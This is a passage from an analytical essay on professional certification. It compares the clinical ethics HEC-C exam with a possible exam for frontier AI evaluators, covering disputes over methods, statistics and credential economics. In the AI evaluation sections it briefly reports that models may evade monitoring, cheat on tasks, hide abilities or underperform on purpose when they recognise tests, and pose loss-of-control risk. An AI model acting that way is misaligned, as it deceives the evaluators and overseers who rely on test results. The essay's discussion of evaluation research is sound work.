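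This reply answers the claim that there is nothing to test, but it doesn't cover the whole outline. One task in the outline is to "identify a range of ethically acceptable options". For the man on the ventilator, most American consultants would include withdrawal if he would have wanted it, but a consultant at an Orthodox Jewish hospital might not. Engelhardt complained that the original *Core Competencies* report gave no serious attention to whether the consultant's role should differ in religious hospitals. An examiner who writes a question about the acceptable range has to decide whose range to use. Engelhardt's objection therefore still applies, but only to a limited set of questions. A careful commission could avoid some of them by asking what the law allows or what a named tradition teaches.

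Bishop, Fanning and Bliton called their contribution to the same 2009 debate, *Of Goals and Goods and Floundering About*, a "dissensus report". The title distinguishes goals from goods. Philosophers often use "goal" for a result people can specify in advance, such as settling a dispute, and "good" for whatever makes an activity worth doing. Consultants can share goals while disagreeing about goods. If the son and daughter both leave the meeting satisfied, one consultant may call it a success while another asks whether anyone took their father's wishes seriously.

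The commission could answer that it tests what consultants do and leaves the purpose of the work to them, but the examination doesn't quite do this. Its outline includes judging the outcomes of consultations, with satisfaction, conflict resolution and knowledge acquisition as examples. The second consultant might think none of these is the purpose of consultation. They are only examples, though, and she could learn to measure satisfaction without believing that it matters most. A survey of tasks can't establish what the work is for, so a pass shouldn't be read as agreement about that.

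### Who gains from a boundary

Giles Scofield, a clinical ethicist with a law degree who worked at the Centre for Clinical Ethics in Toronto, argued in *What Is Medical Ethics Consultation?* (2008) that nobody had properly defined the scope and limits of ethics consultation. Without clear limits, nobody can tell when a consultant has exceeded them or whether doing so was justified. Scofield added that consultants had professional standing without a code of ethics, accreditation standards or licences, so the field could not ensure that they were competent.

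The criticism that the field has no standards is out of date, because ASBH has since adopted a code of ethics and created the HEC-C. The problem of boundaries is harder to dismiss. Scofield's notes quote Nancy King, who thought the *Core Competencies* report had failed to describe the work as something that only people with the right education could and should do. They also quote Edmund Pellegrino, who welcomed the report but thought it muted differing opinions to keep a conciliatory tone. An examination could make both problems worse. It has to separate those who pass from those who fail, and question-writers who rely on a text that plays down disagreement have little warning that an answer is contested.

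Scofield's notes also cite Susan Sherwin, who wrote in 1994 that professionals need to promote their authority, partly by "mystifying their particular knowledge and skills". Her remark fits STADA rather well. Many thoughtful people would sit down with a worried daughter and ask about her mother, but giving that conversation an acronym turns it into something outsiders don't know.

The sociologist Charles Bosk opposed both licensing and certification in a 2003 book chapter whose title included the question "What part of 'no!' was so hard to understand?" The field had already been cautious about compulsory standards. The task force behind the 1998 *Core Competencies* report recommended it only as voluntary guidance and denied that it was considering mandatory guidelines for later. Sociologists have often treated control over who may do the work as central to a profession. Yarmolinsky (2016)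 notes that one of the first tasks of a code of ethics is to define the profession and exclude rivals. Because people can fail an examination, it can do this more effectively than a code.

Antommaria and colleagues reply that certification is not licensure and that the commission has no power over who may practise. Legally, this fully answers any objection that applies only to licensing. But Klugman had pointed out that a certification means something only if employers require it, and the commission's leaders hope that employers will want it. Chris Feudtner, its later chair, said in *Task Force Aims to Grow HEC-C Program* that he hoped hospitals would come to feel they "really ought to have" a certified consultant. The commission's reply to Bosk therefore becomes less convincing as more employers expect consultants to be certified.

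The commission also called the programme "neither definitive nor finished" in the title of its 2020 defence, and invited critics to write questions or join. ASBH has kept revising the underlying standard too. Its *Core Competencies 3rd edition draft* acknowledges that judgements about the "best treatment" often differ depending on whether people start from medical values or from the patient's own. This openness seems genuine, and it is a good answer to the claim that the first examination fixed the field's doctrine for ever.

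An examination is harder to correct when its critics stay away. Trevor Bibler, an ethicist who supported the certification programme and planned to sit the examination, wrote in Baylor College of Medicine's *What makes a 'good' clinical ethicist?* that he knew experts who would not seek certification because they disagreed with it. He himself thought the core references paid too little attention to topics including race, religion, drug abuse and the care of non-citizens. The commission is more likely to hear such criticism from supporters like Bibler than from people who refuse to take part, who probably have the most serious complaints.

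### From survey to examination and back

An examination can come to favour one school of practice even if everyone involved acts in good faith. A certifying body usually builds its examination from a survey of practitioners, as the HEC-C's commission did. This is sensible in a settled trade, but in a divided field it tends to make the largest school's habits the standard of competence, because that school supplies most of the survey answers.

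Teachers then adjust their courses. ASBH's *HEC-C Study Resources* lists a four-hour review course, scheduled for ASBH's October 2026 conference, and a 50-question practice examination with an explanation and a reference for each answer. ASBH also sells a bundle of three of its publications that are core references for the real examination. It partly separates teaching from testing. The committee that wrote the practice questions used only the public outline and references, and the commission endorses no preparation materials. But teachers can still build a course around the outline without seeing any confidential questions.

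Health coaching, another young occupation, has a similar arrangement. According to the NBME, which has long experience of medical examinations, the coaches' certifying examination drew on a 2014 analysis of the job. The coaches' certifying board, the NBHWC, says in its *Content Outline* that the outline is not a curriculum. But candidates still have to keep up with it, and the board directs people who trained before 2026 to a list of changes so that they can catch up with the current competencies.

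Accrediting courses could strengthen the effect. Antommaria and colleagues suggested that the HEC-C might prompt accreditation of training programmes, as certification has in other fields. If an accreditor used the examination outline to judge courses, a programme that taught another method would risk losing its accreditation as well as having a lower pass rate.

The process next depends on employers asking for the credential, and it can easily stop there. Klugman compared the HEC-C with the "Certified in Public Health" examination, which began in 2008. By May 2018 more than 6,000 people had reportedly taken it and ten degree programmes required it for graduation, but he couldn't find a job advertisement that required it. He expected hospitals to be even less interested in the HEC-C, because they can't bill for ethics consultations and checking credentials costs money. Some hospitals have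 since listed the HEC-C as preferred, so he was perhaps too pessimistic, but they can still hire candidates without it.

When employers require certification, people from the favoured school get more of the jobs. They then train more of the newcomers and give more of the answers when the certifying body next surveys the field. The new survey confirms the old examination outline, partly because the first examination influenced who stayed in the field. An outsider might still take the result as evidence that the outline was right.

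Nobody has shown that clinical ethics has gone through this cycle even once. Fewer than 4% of American consultants seem to hold the HEC-C, so most respondents to a survey of the whole field would still be uncertified. The feedback would be much stronger if the commission surveyed mainly certificate holders, who are easier to find, or if hospitals stopped employing uncertified consultants.

### Two schools, one examination

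An invented example shows how fast a field could change. Suppose two schools train equal numbers of equally good consultants. The examination happens to use more of the first school's vocabulary, so 90% of that school's candidates pass, compared with 60% of the second school's. Certified people do all the training, and each school trains a share of the next cohort equal to its share of the latest passes.

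In the first cohort of 100, the first school has 45 of the 75 passes and the second has 30. The first school therefore trains 60% of the next cohort, and the process repeats with each later cohort.

| Cohort | First school's share of trainees | Passes from the first school | Passes from the second school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45 | 30 |
| 2 | 60% | 54 | 24 |
| 3 | 69% | 62 | 18 |
| 4 | 77% | 69 | 14 |
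| 5 | 84% | 75 | 10 |
| 6 | 88% | 80 | 7 |

The odds that a trainee belongs to the first school start at 1 to 1 and grow by a factor of 90/60, or 1.5, with each cohort. After n cohorts they are 1.5ⁿ to 1, so the first school's share of trainees is 1.5ⁿ / (1 + 1.5ⁿ). The overall pass rate rises from 75% to about 87%. The certifying body could easily report this as better training, although neither school has improved.

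The example exaggerates in several ways. Uncertified consultants can teach, and a religious hospital may keep hiring from its own tradition regardless of examination results. The example also assumes a far larger gap in pass rates than the HEC-C could have had at first, when roughly 93% or more of candidates passed. If two equal schools had passed at 96% and 90%, the first school's odds would have grown by a factor of only about 1.07 per cohort, and it would have needed about six rounds to reach 60%. An easy examination can't exclude many people, but a harder one could do more damage in a more divided field, which frontier AI evaluation may well be.

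However, a pass rate covers only the people who sat the examination. Suppose both schools pass at 90%, but a third of the second school's trainees refuse to sit it. The first cohort again has 45 passes from one school and 30 from the other, so the rest of the table is unchanged. The experts Bibler described could reduce their own school's influence by refusing to sit the examination, even if nobody failed.

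The example depends on the two schools being equally good. If the first school's consultants did better work, the same figures would be a sign that the certificate was doing its job. Pass rates alone don't show which is the case. Telling the two apart would require comparing the quality of the consultations using a measure that favours neither school, and clinical ethics doesn't yet have a good one.

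If both schools' trainees are equally willing to sit the examination, equal pass rates stop the drift but don't reverse it. If the commission removed the biased questions after the third cohort had passed, the first school would train 77% of the fourth cohort and of every later one. That is a good reason to compare pass rates by school from the first sitting, before the difference accumulates.

Candidates can also stop the drift by learning the expected answers and keeping their own methods. Klugman, for example, got only two sample questions wrong, so he must have chosen the approved answer to the transplant question even though he thought it was poor. A mediator can learn when the examiners want a recommendation, pass, and go back to mediating. If enough candidates from the second school do this, the pass rates become equal and both methods survive.

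This makes the examination less harmful but also less informative, because a pass partly shows that someone has learned which answers the examiners prefer. The second school also loses teaching time that the first can spend on patients and families. The effect is probably worst for a new school whose methods aren't yet in the reference books. Its students can learn everyone else's answers, but they will earn no marks for what they do differently until the school's founders have written something that the examiners accept as a standard work.

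## What AI evaluators disagree about, and whether enough is settled to examine

AI evaluation has schools of practice too, though they are looser than those in clinical ethics and some evaluators belong to more than one. Evaluators disagree about which harms to look for, whether to test only the model or also the system around it, whether to measure what a model can do or what it tends to do, and which kind of evidence should be decisive. Each dispute could produce an exam question that competent evaluators would answer differently.

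### Which harms come first

METR wrote in its *Progress Report September-November 2025* that it wanted to produce the first comprehensive, industry-wide assessments of the near-term risk of people losing control of frontier AI. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that some researchers and company leaders now think this risk is urgent enough to justify slowing AI development. The case for putting this risk first is that a loss of control may be impossible to correct, whereas a developer can withdraw a biased chatbot and compensate the people it harmed.

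Others want evaluators to start with harms that are already happening. After the UK's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, a writer for AlgoSoc (2023), a Dutch research programme, argued that AI policy had taken a wrong turn towards "safety washing" and that the frontier-model agenda rested on faulty and dangerous assumptions. Evaluators can count cases of present harm and check whether a fix worked, which they can't do with a catastrophe that hasn't happened. For example, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noted in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024) that one investigation found most models often gave wrong answers to questions about an election.

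The two camps overlap more than that exchange suggests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether models manipulate people's beliefs or give harmful advice, as well as whether they help with weapons and cyberattacks. But an evaluator with two weeks can't test for everything. AISI coordinates an international network of government institutes from nine countries and the EU, and the network's French member recommends starting from the decision that the results will inform, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That is good advice for an evaluator with one client, but it is less useful to an examiner, because a government worried about pathogens and a school buying a tutoring program have different decisions to make.

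Suppose the examination asked this:

> You have ten working days to evaluate a chatbot that its developer will release in forty countries, which is enough time for one full study. Should you test (a) whether it helps a novice make a pathogen, (b) whether it evades monitoring when it runs code, (c) how often it gives dangerous medical advice in languages other than English, or (d) whether lonely users come to depend on it?

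Someone from METR would probably choose (b), and someone from public health would have good reasons to choose (c). They could agree on every fact about the chatbot and still give different answers.

### The model or its surroundings

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is the best-known argument against judging safety by testing a model. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which the model never sees, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are also general questions about biology. Even a model that refused to write anything false could summarise true news stories for someone who then added misleading context.

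AI Snake Oil therefore recommends putting most defences against misuse outside the model, such as email scanners. Narayanan and Kapoor think every model is open to misuse, so they would use red teaming to learn what attackers can newly do and give defenders some warning, rather than to test whether a model can be misused. They make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. A certificate in testing models would fit the belief that safety is a property of models, which they suggest has lasted because, if it were true, companies could simply check safety before release.

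Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that choosing between them takes skill. This is a modest claim, since the essay it answered had already allowed exceptions, but later developments support it. That essay assumed a human wrongdoer who hides the context. An AI agent with access to someone's mailbox and browser sees much more of the context, and it can do damage that no user wanted. Cotra wrote in September 2026 of a recent wave of "misalignment incidents", and for those the model's own behaviour matters more than in the phishing example.

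Safety engineers also have this dispute. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts two traditions. Traditional safety engineers work "downstream", judging a self-driving car against particular roads, speed limits and weather. Frontier evaluators work "upstream", on dangers that don't depend on one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control. A downstream engineer can fairly ask what "safe" means without a setting, and an upstream evaluator can answer that developers release general-purpose models before anyone knows all the settings, so somebody has to test them before then.

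In February 2026 the government institutes agreed that evaluators should test whole systems as well as models, but they had not settled how, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Singapore's institute has since published suggestions, such as testing in realistic environments and measuring how a system reached its result as well as the result.

An exam question on this topic could describe a model that, when asked, writes a persuasive email urging a named employee to open an attachment before a deadline. The candidate would have to pass or fail the model. A fraud specialist might fail the model. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably refuse to answer until they knew what was in the attachment and whether the company scans its email.

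### What a model can do, or what it tends to do

Capability tests are meant to measure a model's best performance. The AI Security Institute asks developers for a "helpful only" version, without the training that makes a model refuse, to get as close as it can to what a determined attacker could achieve. The reasoning is that if a model can't carry out a cyberattack even with expert help and its safeguards off, evaluators don't need to know whether it would attempt one.

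This reasoning becomes less useful as models improve. Once several models can carry out the attack, evaluators need to know whether they would, and under what conditions. Cotra thinks evaluators have no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has changed the models' aims or only taught them to do well on the benchmarks. The institutes' network accepts both approaches. It asks evaluators to choose between measuring best-case performance and performance in expected use, based on the purpose of the test.

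An examiner might ask whether a model can produce a working cyberattack if it did so in one of 50 attempts with special prompting and in none of 50 with ordinary prompting. A capability tester would say yes, because if the true rate is 2% and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Someone who studies ordinary behaviour would rather report that the typical user is unlikely to see such an attack. Both should notice that the two results barely differ, since none in 50 is compatible with a true rate of almost 6%. An examiner could mark candidates right or wrong on that statistical point, but not on which finding they chose as the headline.

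### Scores, expert probing and written arguments

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They are cheap to repeat and let evaluators compare many models, which is much of the appeal of METR's time horizon. Critics mostly question what the scores mean outside the test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that nobody has a scale on which each extra point means the same improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature.

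Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, measured a version of this problem by re-estimating the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take humans about thirty minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about two. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Benchmarks are still useful despite this, and Fithian responded by improving the estimates and publishing diagnostic plots beside them.

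Experts who probe a model by hand can follow up a worrying answer, which a fixed test cannot do. The AI Security Institute advised against making strong claims from automated tests alone and planned to use them partly to decide where to investigate further. Its red teaming gave deeper insight but cost more and covered fewer areas. It also usually tried each scenario only once, which can show that something is possible but gives little idea of how often it happens.

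A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's risk reports do a similar job. Both can cover matters no model test would reveal, such as staffing and monitoring, and a reviewer can challenge each step of the reasoning. But the reviewer may see only what the developer chose to write. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, for example, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they described the review as relatively lightweight.

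Cotra has a more basic objection to checking safety cases now. She thinks companies' claims about loss of control are too general to verify or disprove. In her view, evaluators should first produce much more evidence, by forming hypotheses about the risk and finding ways to test them, and should publish as much of it as possible. This matters for an examination because checking a company's argument takes skills close to an auditor's, devising a new test takes a scientist's, and plenty of people are good at only one of these.

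The exam might ask which of three pieces of evidence should decide a model's release. The model scored below the developer's danger threshold on 200 biology questions. A biologist who spent three days with it once obtained advice that she considered dangerous. The developer argues in writing that its monitoring would catch any user who tried the same thing. I expect a benchmark specialist would ask how often the biologist's result recurs, a red-teamer would treat one success as enough, and an auditor would ask for the monitoring records.

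### What an examiner could test now

Much of an evaluator's daily work lies outside these disputes. The network's February 2026 statement lists eight points of agreement. Evaluators should set a clear objective before testing, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, match the test conditions to the purpose, and check quality, for example by reading transcripts. They should describe each evaluation separately, make the main findings understandable to non-specialists, estimate uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. Some of these, such as setting a clear objective, are easy to agree with. By mid-2026 the network had added its first detailed guidance, on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, eliciting capabilities and tracking results.

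Together with the other guidance, this gives an examiner a reasonable amount to work with.

| Competence | Settled enough to examine | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Confidence intervals; fair comparisons between models | How to turn scores into a scale of capability |
| Elicitation (drawing out a model's full ability) | Prompting, tools and extra training; keeping practice tasks separate from test tasks | How much effort is enough before concluding that a model can't do something |
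| Reporting | Model version, active safeguards, scoring method, number of runs, limitations | How closely everyone should follow one template |
| Security | Restricting access to unreleased models and dangerous data | How much detail to publish |
| Conflicts of interest | Declaring ties to the developer | Which ties should disqualify an evaluator |

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government's innovation department (ISED), Canada's institute gives a worked example of the statistics. A model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of scores to expect on other sets of similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%. A second model that answers 87 correctly may therefore be no better. Because both models answered the same questions, an examiner could take this further with a standard paired test, and evaluators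 of every school should accept the result. Even if the second model got right everything that the first did, plus four more, the test would give a 12.5% probability of a gap that large by chance, well above the usual 5% limit. Any other pattern of answers with the same totals would be weaker evidence.

Evaluators stop agreeing on statistics when a measurement needs more assumptions. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, found that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. Accounting for failed human attempts, however, raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. A candidate should be able to explain why the trend is more secure than the horizon estimates, but it would be unwise to examine candidates on the "correct" horizon.

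The most detailed standard is for reporting. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It covers benchmarks for chemical and biological dangers. Its checklist has six parts: the threat, the construction and scoring of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, a human or other baseline, and the interpretation. Under the standard, developers should report, for example, which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, whether anyone compared an AI grader with human graders, and whether people disagreed about what the results meant. If details could help an attacker, developers should give them to an independent third party and publish that party's statement instead.

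McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM assesses how an evaluation is reported, not the evaluation itself. An evaluator could ask twenty easy questions, disclose everything and do well on the checklist, though readers could then see that the test was poor. This is almost ideal for an examiner, since a candidate can list what is missing from a flawed report without taking sides on which harms matter most. But STREAM isn't perfectly neutral, because its first part requires evaluators to report the threat model behind a test, and the government institutes left open whether evaluations should use such models at all. ISED also warns that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage gaming or limit innovation.

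A candidate can learn elicitation techniques, such as giving a model better tools or developing prompts on questions that won't be used for the score. But the AI Security Institute admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to reach the limit of a model's capabilities. If an evaluator doesn't find a capability, the model might lack it, or the evaluator might have stopped too soon.

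Security, too, can be examined only in part. The UK institute gives staff access by role and uses code names for developers and testing exercises, and an examiner could test whether candidates know how to apply such measures. Decisions about publication are harder to examine. ISED proposes openness by default, with different levels of detail for the public, trusted institutions and developers. It also wants evaluators to withhold some test questions so that future models don't train on them, but it doesn't specify how many.

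Evaluators broadly agree that conflicts of interest should be disclosed. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and that they made minor changes after its comments. There is no agreed rule for when such a power should disqualify an evaluator. Pressure could also come from funders. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that much of the early evidence on biological risks from language models came from groups funded by a few organisations in effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe.

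### How quickly the methods age

An examiner would also have to keep up with the field. In January 2026, METR (2026) reported on an enlarged set of tasks and acknowledged that the latest models already failed relatively few of them. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the tasks were nearly used up. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol and its cheating followed in June.

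In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next attempt, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR also gave models tasks that needed judgement. In one, models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Staff rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. The answers have to be judged by people, who may belong to different schools of evaluation.

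Changing the tasks makes even old forecasts hard to score. In January Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought that was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her first forecast, but it comes from different and harder tasks, so it doesn't show which of her views was right.

ASBH had surveyed the field for the HEC-C by February 2017 and held the first examination 21 months later. If an examination for AI evaluators took as long and METR's current trend held, time horizons would grow more than fiftyfold between the survey and the first sitting. It would still be worth testing candidates on confidence intervals, but probably not on how to run a particular suite of tasks.

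Models that recognise tests are another problem, because they could hide an ability or behave better than they would in use. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025*, METR had an AI review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave it further confidence. Reviewing the written reasoning works only while that reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated much less often than its predecessor that it was being tested. This finding has at least two possible explanations. The model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have written down less often that it recognised them. Teaching either explanation as correct in a syllabus would be premature.

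### Certifying a system and certifying a person

The AI Security Institute said the science was "too nascent" for evaluations to certify a system as safe. The statement is undated but probably comes from late 2024, because the article that contains it describes the institute's first year and the Seoul summit of May 2024.

It is unclear whether the institute still thinks so, because its two 2026 posts on the network's work neither repeat nor withdraw the statement. In them, the institute describes progress on comparability, elicitation and good practice, but still treats the testing of whole systems as unfinished. This is consistent with the old view but doesn't confirm it. In September 2026, Cotra described the science of loss-of-control risk as nascent "to put it generously", so at least one prominent evaluator currently holds a view close to the institute's earlier one.

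The statement does not rule out certifying people, because an examiner needs only to tell better practice from worse, while an evaluator certifying a system as safe needs tests that predict harm well enough to justify that conclusion. A doctor can be competent at treating a disease that nobody can cure, partly because she knows which treatments don't work and tells the patient so. Likewise, a competent evaluator should know which conclusions the test results can't support.

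The two claims are partly connected, however. If nobody knows which test results predict a catastrophe, an examiner can't check whether a candidate's verdict on a model is right. The examiner can check only the steps that led to it, and the schools partly disagree about which steps are good. So the immature science allows a certificate in method, but offers little basis for one in judging whether a system is safe.

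### Disputes that events may settle

Some of the disputes among AI evaluators concern facts, so they should end sooner than the dispute among clinical ethics consultants over whether to make recommendations. Anthropic has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which it would cross if its models' capabilities improved twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if AI was plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) read METR's public study and concluded, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another year of models should make it clearer who was right, whereas no such experiment could settle the disagreement between the son and daughter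 in the ventilator case.

Disagreements about the risk of rare disasters are also factual, but events settle them slowly. Suppose one evaluator puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. The first would give ten years without a catastrophe a probability of about 90%, and the second about 99%. Such a decade would therefore barely favour the second evaluator, although a tenfold difference in risk could justify very different rules. If the first evaluator spends her ten days with a chatbot testing for loss of control while her colleague tests its medical advice, they may be disagreeing about which matters more, and no later event will settle that.

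## What a credential tells a buyer, and how payment can undo it

Although an examination in statistics, testing methods and reporting would leave out much of what AI evaluators argue about, it could help a buyer who has no other way to tell a careful evaluator from a careless one. Economists have studied this problem since 1970, mostly in markets where the buyer wants good work, but the company that buys an AI evaluation may not want it.

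### Why careful sellers leave a market

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how good products can disappear from a market when only the sellers know which ones are good. His main example was used cars, and a "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. In dollar terms, his model has owners who value their cars at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and buyers who would value any given car 50% more than its owner does. If buyers could see each car's quality, there would be plenty of trade.

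Suppose they can't, and the going price is $1,000. Owners offer only the cars they value at less than $1,000, which they value at $500 on average. The average car on offer is worth $750 to a buyer, who won't pay $1,000 for it. If the price drops to $750, owners withdraw the cars they value at more than that, the average value to owners falls to $375, and buyers will pay only about $560. The same thing happens at every price, so nobody sells anything.

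The same could happen in AI evaluation. Suppose a careful evaluation costs $60,000 to carry out and is worth $100,000 to the buyer, while a careless one costs $20,000 and is worth nothing. If half of evaluators are careful and buyers can't tell which half, a buyer will pay at most $50,000. Careful evaluators would lose at least $10,000 on every job, so they would leave or become careless, and buyers who realised this would stop paying for evaluations.

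Akerlof listed several institutions that can rescue such a market, including guarantees, brand names and licences. Guarantees would be little use for frontier AI, because an evaluator who overlooked a model's ability to help make a pathogen could hardly compensate the victims. Brand names already help to some extent, since a developer that gives METR access gains something from METR's reputation. A certificate could help a new group more than it would help METR, because the new group has no reputation yet. Akerlof also warned that private institutions of this kind can become "concentrations of power", with bad effects of their own.

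In 1979 the economist Hayne Leland showed that this loss of quality is a general feature of markets where sellers know more than buyers. He examined minimum standards as a remedy and found that they raise welfare in some cases but are not generally the best possible solution. He also found that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland accepted that certification would probably do better than licensing even where licensing helps.

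Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that the lemons problem is general but argued that it does not by itself justify a minimum standard. In his model, the market need not supply too little quality if suppliers have decreasing opportunity costs, which presumably means that better suppliers give up less by staying in the trade. The opposite is probably true of AI evaluators. The best could earn more at an AI company, so a market that underpays careful work would tend to lose them first.

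### Friedman's objection to licences

In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Milton Friedman (1962) argued that licensing mainly serves people who already have licences. He observed that members of an occupation usually push for licensing, while customers cheated by bad practitioners rarely do. Barbers have a strong interest in the rules for barbers, but their customers spend too little on haircuts to lobby the state legislature. Friedman quoted the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn's figure that 75% of American licensing boards consisted entirely of licensed practitioners. Some licensing requirements had little to do with competence. A Maryland law that the courts later struck down required new barbers to study the histology of hair, skin, muscles and nerves, and Texas required pharmacists to swear that they were not Communists.

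Friedman also noticed that people excluded by a licence go into other occupations and lose interest in the rules, so those with the best reason to change a bad standard stop trying.

He thought certification did much less harm, because customers can still hire someone without a certificate. If certified practitioners make entry too difficult, their prices rise until customers switch to uncertified ones. He also thought certification answered the usual argument for licensing, that the public cannot judge practitioners. A certificate gives people the information they need, and if they then choose someone uncertified, that is their own business. He doubted that governments needed to do much certifying, since private testing agencies, colleges and even department stores already did it. But he conceded that a private certifier may struggle to earn a living from information that one customer can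 pass on to another.

Friedman still saw a danger in certification, because he expected practitioners to push for registration to become certification, and then licensing. His example was accountancy. In most states anyone could work as an accountant, but many states were reserving more and more tasks for certified public accountants (CPAs).

Friedman's case for preferring certification to licensing is weaker for frontier AI than for barbers. Customers can switch to uncertified evaluators only if there are some, and few organisations can test a frontier model rigorously. A developer that picks a bad evaluator also puts other people at risk, unlike a man who picks a bad barber. Friedman accepted that harm to third parties could in principle justify a licence, giving the example of an incompetent doctor who causes an epidemic, which is quite close to some of the risks that AI evaluators test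 for. But a licence would reduce those risks only if the examination behind it could distinguish good evaluators from bad ones.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose 100 people take an exam for evaluators and 50 of them are competent. If 90% of the competent candidates and 30% of the others pass, 45 competent people and 15 others get certificates. A buyer who hires from the certified group has a 75% chance of getting a competent evaluator, compared with 50% without the exam.

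Now suppose the examination mostly tests vocabulary, as Klugman feared the HEC-C would. Perhaps 80% of the competent candidates pass, but so do 70% of the others, because they have learned the words. Only 40 of the 75 certificate holders (53%) are then competent.

| | Examination that mostly tests competence | Examination that mostly tests vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Competent candidates who pass | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
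| Other candidates who pass | 15 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Chance that someone who passed is competent | 75% | 53% |
| Chance that someone who failed is competent | 12.5% | 40% |
| Most a buyer would pay for an evaluation | $75,000 | $53,000 |

The last row uses the earlier prices and assumes that competent evaluators do careful work. A careful evaluation costs $60,000, so careful evaluators could stay in business under the first examination but not under the vocabulary test. That test also fails ten competent people instead of five, and an employer who insists on the certificate will turn them away.

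A pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is competent by the ratio of the competent candidates' pass rate to everyone else's. That ratio is 90/30, or 3, for the better examination and 80/70, or about 1.14, for the vocabulary test. The chance that a certificate holder is competent also depends on the share of candidates who are competent. For the better examination, that chance would be 43% if 20% of candidates were competent and 92% if 80% were.

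Buyers can't usually see either pass rate. They may see the overall rate, which is 60% for the better examination and 75% for the worse one, but a lower rate doesn't show that an examination is better, because it can fail many people for the wrong reasons. A very high overall rate is more informative, because it limits how much a pass can raise a buyer's estimate that someone is competent. The HEC-C's early pass rate was roughly 93% or more. If only half of the candidates had been competent, a pass could have raised a hospital's estimate from 50% to at most 54% (50/93), even if every competent candidate had passed. Far more than half of those early volunteers were probably competent, but in that case a hospital could have learned most of this from the fact that they had applied.

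### Whether licences raise quality or only prices

Much of the evidence on what credentials do concerns licences, because American states license different occupations and economists can compare the states. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) uses a national survey that has asked workers about licences since 2015. It looks at occupations that some states license and others don't, such as dental assistants, who are licensed in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin. It then estimates what happens when an occupation in a state goes from entirely unlicensed to entirely licensed.

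Wages rose by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, while employment fell by 29%. Kleiner and Soltas had no direct measure of quality, so they inferred it from spending, reasoning that customers who keep buying at a higher price must value the work more. By this measure, customers' higher valuation offset 80% of the price increase. So licensing seemed to improve the work, or at least customers' confidence in it, but not quite enough to justify the price increase.

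Licensing an occupation destroyed about 12% of the value that workers and customers got from it. Most of the loss fell on workers, because higher wages repaid only about 60% of the cost of the required training. Kleiner and Soltas point out that workers already in an occupation can escape this cost if the law exempts them, which would explain why these workers often support licensing.

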